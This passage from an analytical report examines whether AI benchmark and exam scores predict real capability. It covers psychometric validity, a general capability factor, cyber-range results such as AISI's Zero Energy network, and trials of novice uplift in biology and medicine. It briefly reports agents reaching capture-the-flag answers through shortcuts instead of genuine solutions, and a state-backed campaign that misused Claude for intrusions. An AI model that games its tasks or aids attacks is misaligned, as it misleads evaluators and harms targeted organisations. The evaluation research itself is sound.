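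Many of the direct comparisons between people and models use personality questionnaires, and in these the findings about people have carried over poorly. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the factor loadings (how strongly each question is related to each trait) estimated from models' answers differed substantially from those estimated from people's.

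*GYROval* (2026) summarises a larger comparison by Meyer and colleagues, with 56 models and 29 questionnaires. These questionnaires often include opposite statements, like "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree less with its opposite (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas models tended to agree more with the opposite too (0.61 to 0.81). Response bias, meaning habits of answering unrelated to the trait being measured, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's.

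These results may not apply to exams, where answers are right or wrong. But a habit of agreeing could affect a test like VCT, in which candidates accept or reject each statement in a list.

Studies of school and college exams are more encouraging. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had six models answer college algebra questions. Difficulty estimates based on GPT-3.5's answers correlated at more than 0.8 with those from students. But according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), how closely question difficulty for models matches difficulty for people varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian school exam with 1,031 questions, estimates from ten models understated how hard the questions were for people.

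Even if questions had exactly the same order of difficulty for people and models, this would not establish measurement invariance. If every question were easier for models by the same amount, the order would be the same, but equal scores would not mean equal ability.

Invariance can fail among models too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how models answer the same questions in different languages. On average, 48.3% of the questions in a set of mathematics problems behaved differently in another language than in English, as did 31.8% of those in MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects. Sühr and colleagues also point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 on chemistry, so training a model on law could raise its overall score without making it more generally able.

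None of these studies used an exam on dangerous knowledge. Testing such an exam for invariance would require many people and many models to answer the same questions, but SecureBio's virologists each answered questions in their own specialities. Even if invariance held, meaning that the exam measured the same ability in people and models, that ability might not lead to the same performance when one group has practised and the other has not.

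### A general factor among models

Defenders of exam-style tests can rely on evidence from models alone. If models that do well on one test do well on almost every other, an exam may predict practical performance, whatever causes the scores. Psychologists have long found this pattern in people's results on mental tests. They attribute it to a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation across tests.

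Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculating the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated it from 12 benchmarks of general capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the same method to predict how models would do on new tasks.

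Later studies used larger or newer samples. Kearns analysed a public leaderboard of downloadable models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis that includes the leading commercial models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation accounted for by one component or factor |
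|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Ren and colleagues, models without chat training | 27 | 12 | 78% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 18 at a time | at least 73% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. The average correlation between pairs of the 12 benchmarks was 0.79, far higher than the correlation between most hiring tests and job performance.

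The pattern extends to some tests with quite different purposes, including benchmarks that developers use to measure safety. Ren and colleagues found that general capability correlated at 0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and at 0.82 with scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge.

But on MACHIAVELLI, which measures how models behave in text adventure games, more capable models tended to behave less ethically (a correlation of −0.50). Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows may follow general capability more closely than tests of how it tends to behave, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. This exception may matter less for dangerous capability, which is mainly about what a model can do.

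### Predicting longer tasks from simpler tests

The general factor is more useful to an evaluator if it also predicts multi-step work. Ruan and colleagues summarised each model's scores on standard benchmarks in a few numbers. Using weaker models, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating those numbers to performance on a harder task, then used the curve to predict how stronger models would perform. They report that scores on simple benchmarks precisely predicted the performance of models such as GPT-4 on agentic tasks.

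Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models to test several ways of predicting scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. They always fitted the curve to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when the predictor was a general capability score from the other five benchmarks, 10.2 points when it was training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) and 14.6 points when it was release date.

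The researchers then forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and 66% of the hacking exercises in Cybench. They based those forecasts on a general score from users' votes on chatbots, and they had checked their methods only on six simpler benchmarks.

Zhu's study gives more recent evidence on practical work. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or require models to use tools over many steps. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four from the average of the other 11, which accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release date and model scale alone. However, the 11 included the other three practical benchmarks, so the study didn't test whether exams alone predict practical work. Zhu notes that removing all four at once would have been a sharper test.

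Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. In related work that Zhu cites, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. Researchers can use such a scale to compare models that took different tests, but they have to assume that a single dimension describes the models well enough.

### How progress over time creates correlations

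Newer models are better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across models from different years. Take eight invented models with scores on a bread exam and on a task in which they must run a programmable bread machine:

| Model | Released | Exam | Bread machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 2025 | 35 | 45 |
| C | 2025 | 45 | 35 |
| D | 2025 | 45 | 45 |
| E | 2026 | 55 | 55 |
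| F | 2026 | 55 | 65 |
| G | 2026 | 65 | 55 |
| H | 2026 | 65 | 65 |

The correlation between exam and task scores is 0.8 across all eight models, but zero among the four models from each year. If one 2026 model scored 65 on the exam and another scored 55, we could not use those scores to predict which would run the machine better.

The partial correlation shows how closely two tests are related after allowing for a third variable, such as date:

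partial r = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with date. In the example, a and b are both about 0.89, so ab is 0.8 and the partial correlation is zero. When the tests correlate less strongly with date, controlling for date lowers the correlation between them by less. If two tests correlate at 0.79, as Zhu's did on average, and each correlates with date at 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.59.

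Training compute can have the same effect. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores among chat models correlated at 0.83 with compute, about as strongly as with general capability. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both correlations were about 0.77. Sühr and colleagues argue that benchmarks may correlate simply because they all reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data.

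If so, a high exam score can still be a warning sign, but it may add little to what an evaluator could infer from the model's compute or release date.

### Separating capability from size and date

Kearns tried to separate general capability from model size, using data from 4,395 models on 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle, such as recognising sarcasm and answering questions about a table of penguins. The average correlation between scores on two kinds of puzzle was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict. Models that did well for their size on one kind of puzzle therefore tended to do well for their size on others.

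Kearns then fitted latent factor models. These treat each score as the result of a few hidden capabilities, plus an error specific to that test. In symbols:

x = Lf + e

The vector x contains a model's scores, f contains its hidden capabilities, e contains the errors, and L is a table of how much each score depends on each capability. A principal component has no separate term for a test's quirks, such as confusing instructions, so they can distort the estimate of capability. Kearns's new version also lets each capability depend on the model's size, and it replaces the usual straight-line relationship between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped curve, because scores flatten near the guessing rate and near 100%.

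In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. In the new version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But a version with the curve and no term for size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the new version's result is weak evidence that the factor was only a proxy for size.

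The prediction test also suggests that capability is more than size. Kearns held out one kind of puzzle at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that puzzle, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the new version, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

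Thousands of models also provide less evidence than thousands of independent ones would. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the same leaderboard are modified copies of a few original models. They analysed more than 4,000 entries and found support for a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. They also found that larger models can do better on one benchmark but worse on another, so a generally capable model may still be poor at a particular task.

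Developers often keep the size of leading models secret, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In Zhu's latent factor analysis, the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the true effect of date could be large or zero. After the adjustment, the four practical benchmarks still did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. But using three factors instead of a simple average raised the share of variation predicted from 77% to 81%, which suggests that a single number leaves out some useful information.

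### When the correlation helps an evaluator

Whether to adjust for date depends on the decision. Someone choosing which of several current models to restrict needs a test that separates models of the same age, so the adjusted correlation matters. The trend over time is also useful for judging whether the next generation might cross a danger threshold. Newer models are more capable, and adjusting for date removes some of that progress along with everything else that changed.

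But the trend is a poor guide if a developer changes a model's exam score without a matching change in its practical ability. In the bread example, training model D on leaked exam questions might raise its exam score from 45 to 65 without improving its use of the machine. Removing virology papers from a model's training data could also lower its exam score more than its ability to do related work, especially if the model can look things up.

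Models' scores can also change when their rankings don't, which is a problem for anyone setting a threshold. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models consistently, at least when the models have similar training data. But they cite researchers who recreated a well-known image recognition test and found that the models' accuracy changed considerably while their ranking hardly changed.

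The general factor also comes from tests that models complete alone on a computer. It is therefore much better evidence that exam scores predict performance on multi-step computer work than that they predict what a person can do with the model's help or what will work in a wet lab.

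## Cyber attacks and software, where the whole task can be run

In hacking and programming, researchers can compare exam scores with performance on the whole task. Nobody can safely let a model make a pathogen to see whether it succeeds, but an evaluator can build a mock company network, isolate it from the internet and tell the model to break in. Programming allows an even closer check, because researchers can ask a model to fix a bug in a real program, then ask the program's maintainers whether they would accept the fix.

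### From quizzes to simulated networks

Cyber tests range from exam-style questions to whole attacks. *PACEbench* (2025), a set of hacking tests, sorts earlier tests roughly by how practical they are. It ranks question sets as the least practical, such as WMDP's cybersecurity section and CyberMetric, which has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects like cryptography and network security.

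In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the candidate must find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The puzzle's designer put the weakness there, so the candidate knows that a solution exists. In other benchmarks, the model must exploit flaws that researchers have already found in real software, working on a controlled copy. The most realistic tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when something fails.

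The question sets no longer separate the best models. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) gave five models 4,500 of the CyberMetric questions in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, and all five scored between 87% and 89%.

Puzzles stayed difficult for models only a little longer. Before April 2025, no model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) expert-level puzzles. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the best models solved nearly all medium to hard puzzles.

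A model can also retrieve a flag without doing the intended work. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how six models reached each flag. On Cybench, a widely used set of puzzles, the models typically retrieved the flag in 36% of runs, and only 62% of those successes were genuine. Across the puzzle sets, 89% of genuine solutions reached the stage of exploiting a weakness, compared with 42% of shortcuts.

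Results on known flaws depend heavily on how old the flaws are. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the perfect score was a poor predictor of the model's performance on recent flaws.

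### Three networks in eight months

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second network, Cooling Tower. Each version made only ten attempts, so the newer one's improvement on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance.

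AISI meanwhile spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had broken in on every completed run.

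| Network | Model | Results published | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
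| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated equipment fault ended it early. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its networks before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold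 in the network would.

Other conditions are harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test required.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs against this network. If the runs were independent, its true success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The runs are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against other networks.

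### How well the simpler tests predicted the harder ones

Multiple-choice scores barely predicted results on practical tasks. Four of the models in Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' study were tested on both CyberMetric (multiple-choice questions) and Cybench (practical puzzles). Qwen3-32B got 88% of the questions right and solved 10% of the puzzles, while alias1 got 89% right and solved 31%. CyberMetric is saturated for these models, though it might still separate them from much weaker ones.

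Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that security knowledge does not imply an ability to attack or defend. They work for Alias Robotics, which makes the alias1 model. They contrast scores of about 70% on knowledge tests with success rates of 20% to 40% in contests where models attack each other's systems while defending their own. This part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the success rates are shares of matches won and so count draws as failures. GPT-5 won 40% of its matches, drew 40% and lost 20%, so it won twice as often as it lost.

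Easy puzzles did not predict results on The Last Ones either. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" puzzles, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well, according to UC Today, a trade publication. But on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Expert puzzles were a better guide to which models could finish The Last Ones. In *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, gentic news reports puzzle scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Only the two highest scorers had finished The Last Ones. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but a general factor would produce this pattern.

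Models soon scored at or near the maximum on the hardest isolated tasks too. AISI's six longest tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. By May, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 came close, but neither could reliably finish The Last Ones.

The clearest comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. The security testing company Irregular gave both models the same three sets of tests, described in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and AISI later ran both on Zero Energy.

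| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks on avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | No successful runs | All 11 completed runs |

On the isolated network attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra looked slightly better than its predecessor. On Zero Energy, the predecessor always failed, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts. The multi-stage scenarios came closer to showing this change, but even the 59% result there would not have led anyone to expect success on every attempt.

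Part of the difference may come from elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time, more computing power or different prompts. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* reports that giving a model agent tools raised its score more than moving to the next generation of models did, on every benchmark the paper covers.

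Experts' judgements of difficulty did not always predict a model's success either. Irregular grouped the challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of those rated easy and 17% of those rated hard.

Trends on isolated tasks correctly showed that models were improving but underestimated how fast. AISI tracks the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend too.

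### Why single steps and whole attacks come apart

An exam gives credit for each question separately, whereas one mistake can end an attack. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰. If p is 90%, the chance of finishing is 35%, and if p is 99%, it is 90%. Raising the success rate on each step by nine percentage points more than doubles the chance of finishing. With 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, the same improvement raises that chance from 3% to 72%.

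Real steps are not equally hard. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard, that success rate would imply about a 96% chance of completing each one, and failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. AISI's average across all ten attempts was 22 steps, which means the seven failures averaged about 18. With only seven failures, chance could explain the difference, but so could a few especially hard steps late in the attack.

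The calculation also treats every error as final, although an agent can often notice that something has gone wrong and try again. If each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and the agent notices a failure with probability d, its chance of eventually completing the step is:

p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

The formula allows as many retries as the agent needs. The table shows the results for a model that succeeds on 90% of first tries.

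| Failures the model notices | One step | Ten steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| Half | 94.7% | 58% | 18% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 90% | 70% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

This model would score 90% in every row on a test that allowed only one try at each step. Its success on a 32-step attack could therefore rise from 3% to 97% while its score on single steps stayed the same. This may be why GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on a network where its predecessor had always failed.

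There is some evidence for this explanation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the company's multi-stage scenarios, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. On Zero Energy, the successful models repaired their own tools. AISI also found that models kept making progress on The Last Ones as their computing budget increased, which would allow more retries. But neither organisation has published a separate measurement of how often models notice their mistakes, so the explanation is likely, but nobody has tested it directly.

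An attacker may also be able to start the whole attack again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if failure has few consequences for the attacker.

### Code that passes its tests

In programming, too, work that passes a test may not be finished. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review changes that AI agents had written. In results published in March 2026, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Some of the code was badly written, and some broke other parts of the program. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

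METR has also tested whether AI helps programmers work faster. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Even skilled users can therefore badly misjudge how much a model helps them.

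That result soon went out of date. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial who took part again now worked about 18% faster with AI, though the 95% interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considered the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and others held back tasks they did not want to do unaided, which probably made AI look less useful than it was.

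Newer benchmarks are designed to measure the outcome that matters to a project. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

The gap between passing a test and producing useful work may be smaller for cyber attacks than for ordinary software. Ordinary code must be readable and fit in with the rest of the program because people have to maintain it for years, whereas an attacker's code can be messy and needs to work only once. On a cyber range, a model succeeds if it takes control of the network, which is also what a real attacker would want.

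### Defenders and unfamiliar systems

Even a simulated network leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult, most importantly people who fight back. On The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations must include active defenders, not just puzzles and passive targets.

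Errors would matter more if defenders were watching the network. The model that succeeds on 90% of first tries and notices 90% of its failures has a 90% chance of completing ten steps and a 70% chance of completing 32. If a security team caught it and threw it out after half of its failed tries, those chances would fall to 55% and 15%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a model that succeeds on an unwatched network may fail on a watched one. Avoiding detection was also the one skill in Irregular's isolated tasks that hardly improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

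Some evaluators have begun to add defences. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models against a defended network and, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, scored them using the network's logs instead of the models' own claims. Claude Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt that started with an employee's login. On *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of simulated networks, models completed some tasks that required getting past security software.

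Evaluators use "hardened" to mean different things. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it every time. Irregular reports that the same model never succeeded against a "fully hardened" target and solved none of the challenges in its most difficult group. Both findings can be right, because AISI's network had no defenders on watch and the model started with extra access. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it.

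A network may also fail to test the kind of system it was built to represent. AISI designed Cooling Tower to cover operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

Test networks can make an attack look easier than it is if evaluators don't clean them properly. RAND's researchers saw one model use progress that another model had made earlier on the same target. This would inflate a test score, but it could also happen on a real network whose owner hadn't fully dealt with an earlier break-in.

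### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks provide another check on these tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls the attacks the first publicly documented state-backed campaign in which a leading model ran most of the operation.

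Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The attackers broke into only a small number of the organisations they targeted. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

This campaign took place about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones. An evaluator who relied on that network in September 2025 would have found, correctly, that no model could complete the attack alone, and might have concluded that no model could yet run most of a real attack. But the attackers didn't need a model that could work alone, because they could step in when it went wrong, and with 30 targets they could fail at most and still break into some.

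Attackers have since used AI with less supervision and on a larger scale. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a group of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several boundaries between parts of a system. In November 2026, according to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

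These attacks resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy. For weakly defended targets, the price of an attempt may matter more than whether the best model can break into a well-built network. A cheap model that succeeds one time in ten could do a lot of damage.

The public record of real attacks also has gaps. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's own service. A developer cannot observe an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers, and the intruders who are best at avoiding detection are the least likely to be counted.

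## When people use a model on written tasks

When a person works with a model, the result depends on both. The person can correct the model's mistakes, as the GTG-1002 attackers did, but can also leave out an important detail or ignore good advice. An exam that the model takes alone doesn't measure these effects. Researchers have measured them by giving people a model and a task they can finish on paper or on a screen.

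### Novices with biology questions

The broadest of these trials comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies their training data. Zhang and colleagues gave two groups of novices tasks from eight benchmarks, including VCT, HPCT, MBCT and World-Class Biology.

The first group was ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film. They answered exam-style questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use only the internet and tasks where they could also use several leading models of mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second group was 47 people who had studied science or engineering and could program. They did longer computer tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly chose who could use models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most exam questions to 13 hours for a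 multi-part virology design task.

The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, by a factor of about three and a half. If accuracy without models is 5%, the interval implies an accuracy with them of 12% to 27%.

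| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| HPCT | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| DNA fragment design | 17% | 78% | No comparison |
| Virology design in several parts | 58% | 53% | No comparison |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, MBCT, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%.

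The virology design task was the only benchmark on which models didn't help. All participants received the main published paper on the subject, which probably left the models with less to add. Both groups also scored zero on a task about getting past the screening of DNA orders.

### How much the novices gained

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI models, objects that 17% is still a low score. But a low percentage on VCT, HPCT and MBCT can represent a lot of knowledge, because these tests use all-or-nothing marking and even experts score low on them.

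The comparison with experts has a more serious problem. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. With equal time, the experts might have kept their lead.

SecureBio's choice of questions also makes models look more useful. VCT leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so novices who had only the web were bound to do badly. The result measures how much models help when a web search fails, and they may help less with tasks that novices can partly research themselves.

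The exam results also depend on ten people, however many questions they answered. Some had experience in testing models or writing prompts, which may have made them better at using the model than most novices. Participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a strong motive.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. *Novice Uplift?* replies that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, and that only the virology design task was likely to. This goes too far, since HPCT is about work with dangerous pathogens. But the 89.6% is still weak evidence, because the labels behind it seem unreliable. The researchers used language models to label participants' written comments, and the labels recorded a model's refusal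 for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no model.

### Worse than the model alone

Novices with models often scored lower than the models alone. On MBCT, the novices scored 25% and the models scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42% and 61%. A novice who pasted each MBCT question into a good model and copied the answer could have scored about twice as high as the group did.

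On HPCT, novices with models did about as well as the average model, at 41%. They beat the models by a clear margin only on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many subjects, where they scored 28% against 11% for the average model and 21% for the best. That result is doubtful because the novices worked on only 18 of the questions, so 28% means about five correct answers, and the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 53%. A few participants had also found questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

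About 83% of participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one, and these novices often couldn't. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

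### The public with medical questions

A much larger trial found that models did not help people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. For each case, participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

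The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
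|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

People in the control group, who didn't use the models, were more likely to name a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues report that their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of people with models. The control group's rate of about 47% is an estimate from that ratio, assuming people with models succeeded a third of the time.

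Several differences could explain why models helped Zhang's novices but not Bean's participants. Zhang's novices had newer models and hours to compare several of them. Their questions were already written out, often with a list of possible answers, so they could paste in everything the model needed. Without a model, people can look up the common conditions in Bean's medical cases on a good public website, whereas much of the biology in Zhang's study was hard to find online. The same model can therefore help a lot on one task and not at all on another.

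The medical trial ran in 2024, and better models might give different results. Its participants earned £2.25 each for imagining they were ill. Someone planning an attack would probably put in more effort, so the trial is better evidence of how answers get lost between a model and its user than of how often a determined person would lose them.

### Where the right answer gets lost

In the medical trial, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full case. The transcripts show that this fell to about 69% when the models conversed with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time.

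The first loss came partly from missing details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those conversations, but not in the other nine. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One participant held back information to test the model's suggestions.

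The models also made mistakes that they hadn't made when given the full case. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss occurred when participants didn't use a right answer the model had given. A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations but appeared in under 34.5% of final answers, so participants adopted a right suggestion at most about half the time.

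Participants also had trouble recognising wrong answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions in each conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

These figures can be combined into a rough model of the whole process:

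share of correct final answers = a × b × c

Here a is how often the model is right with full information, b is the share of those right answers that it still gives in conversation with a person, and c is the share of those that the person adopts. In the medical trial a was 0.95, b was about 0.72 and c was at most about 0.50, for a product of about 0.34. Raising a to 1 would increase the product only to 0.36, while raising both b and c to 0.9 would increase it to 0.77. An exam mainly measures a, which had almost no room to improve.

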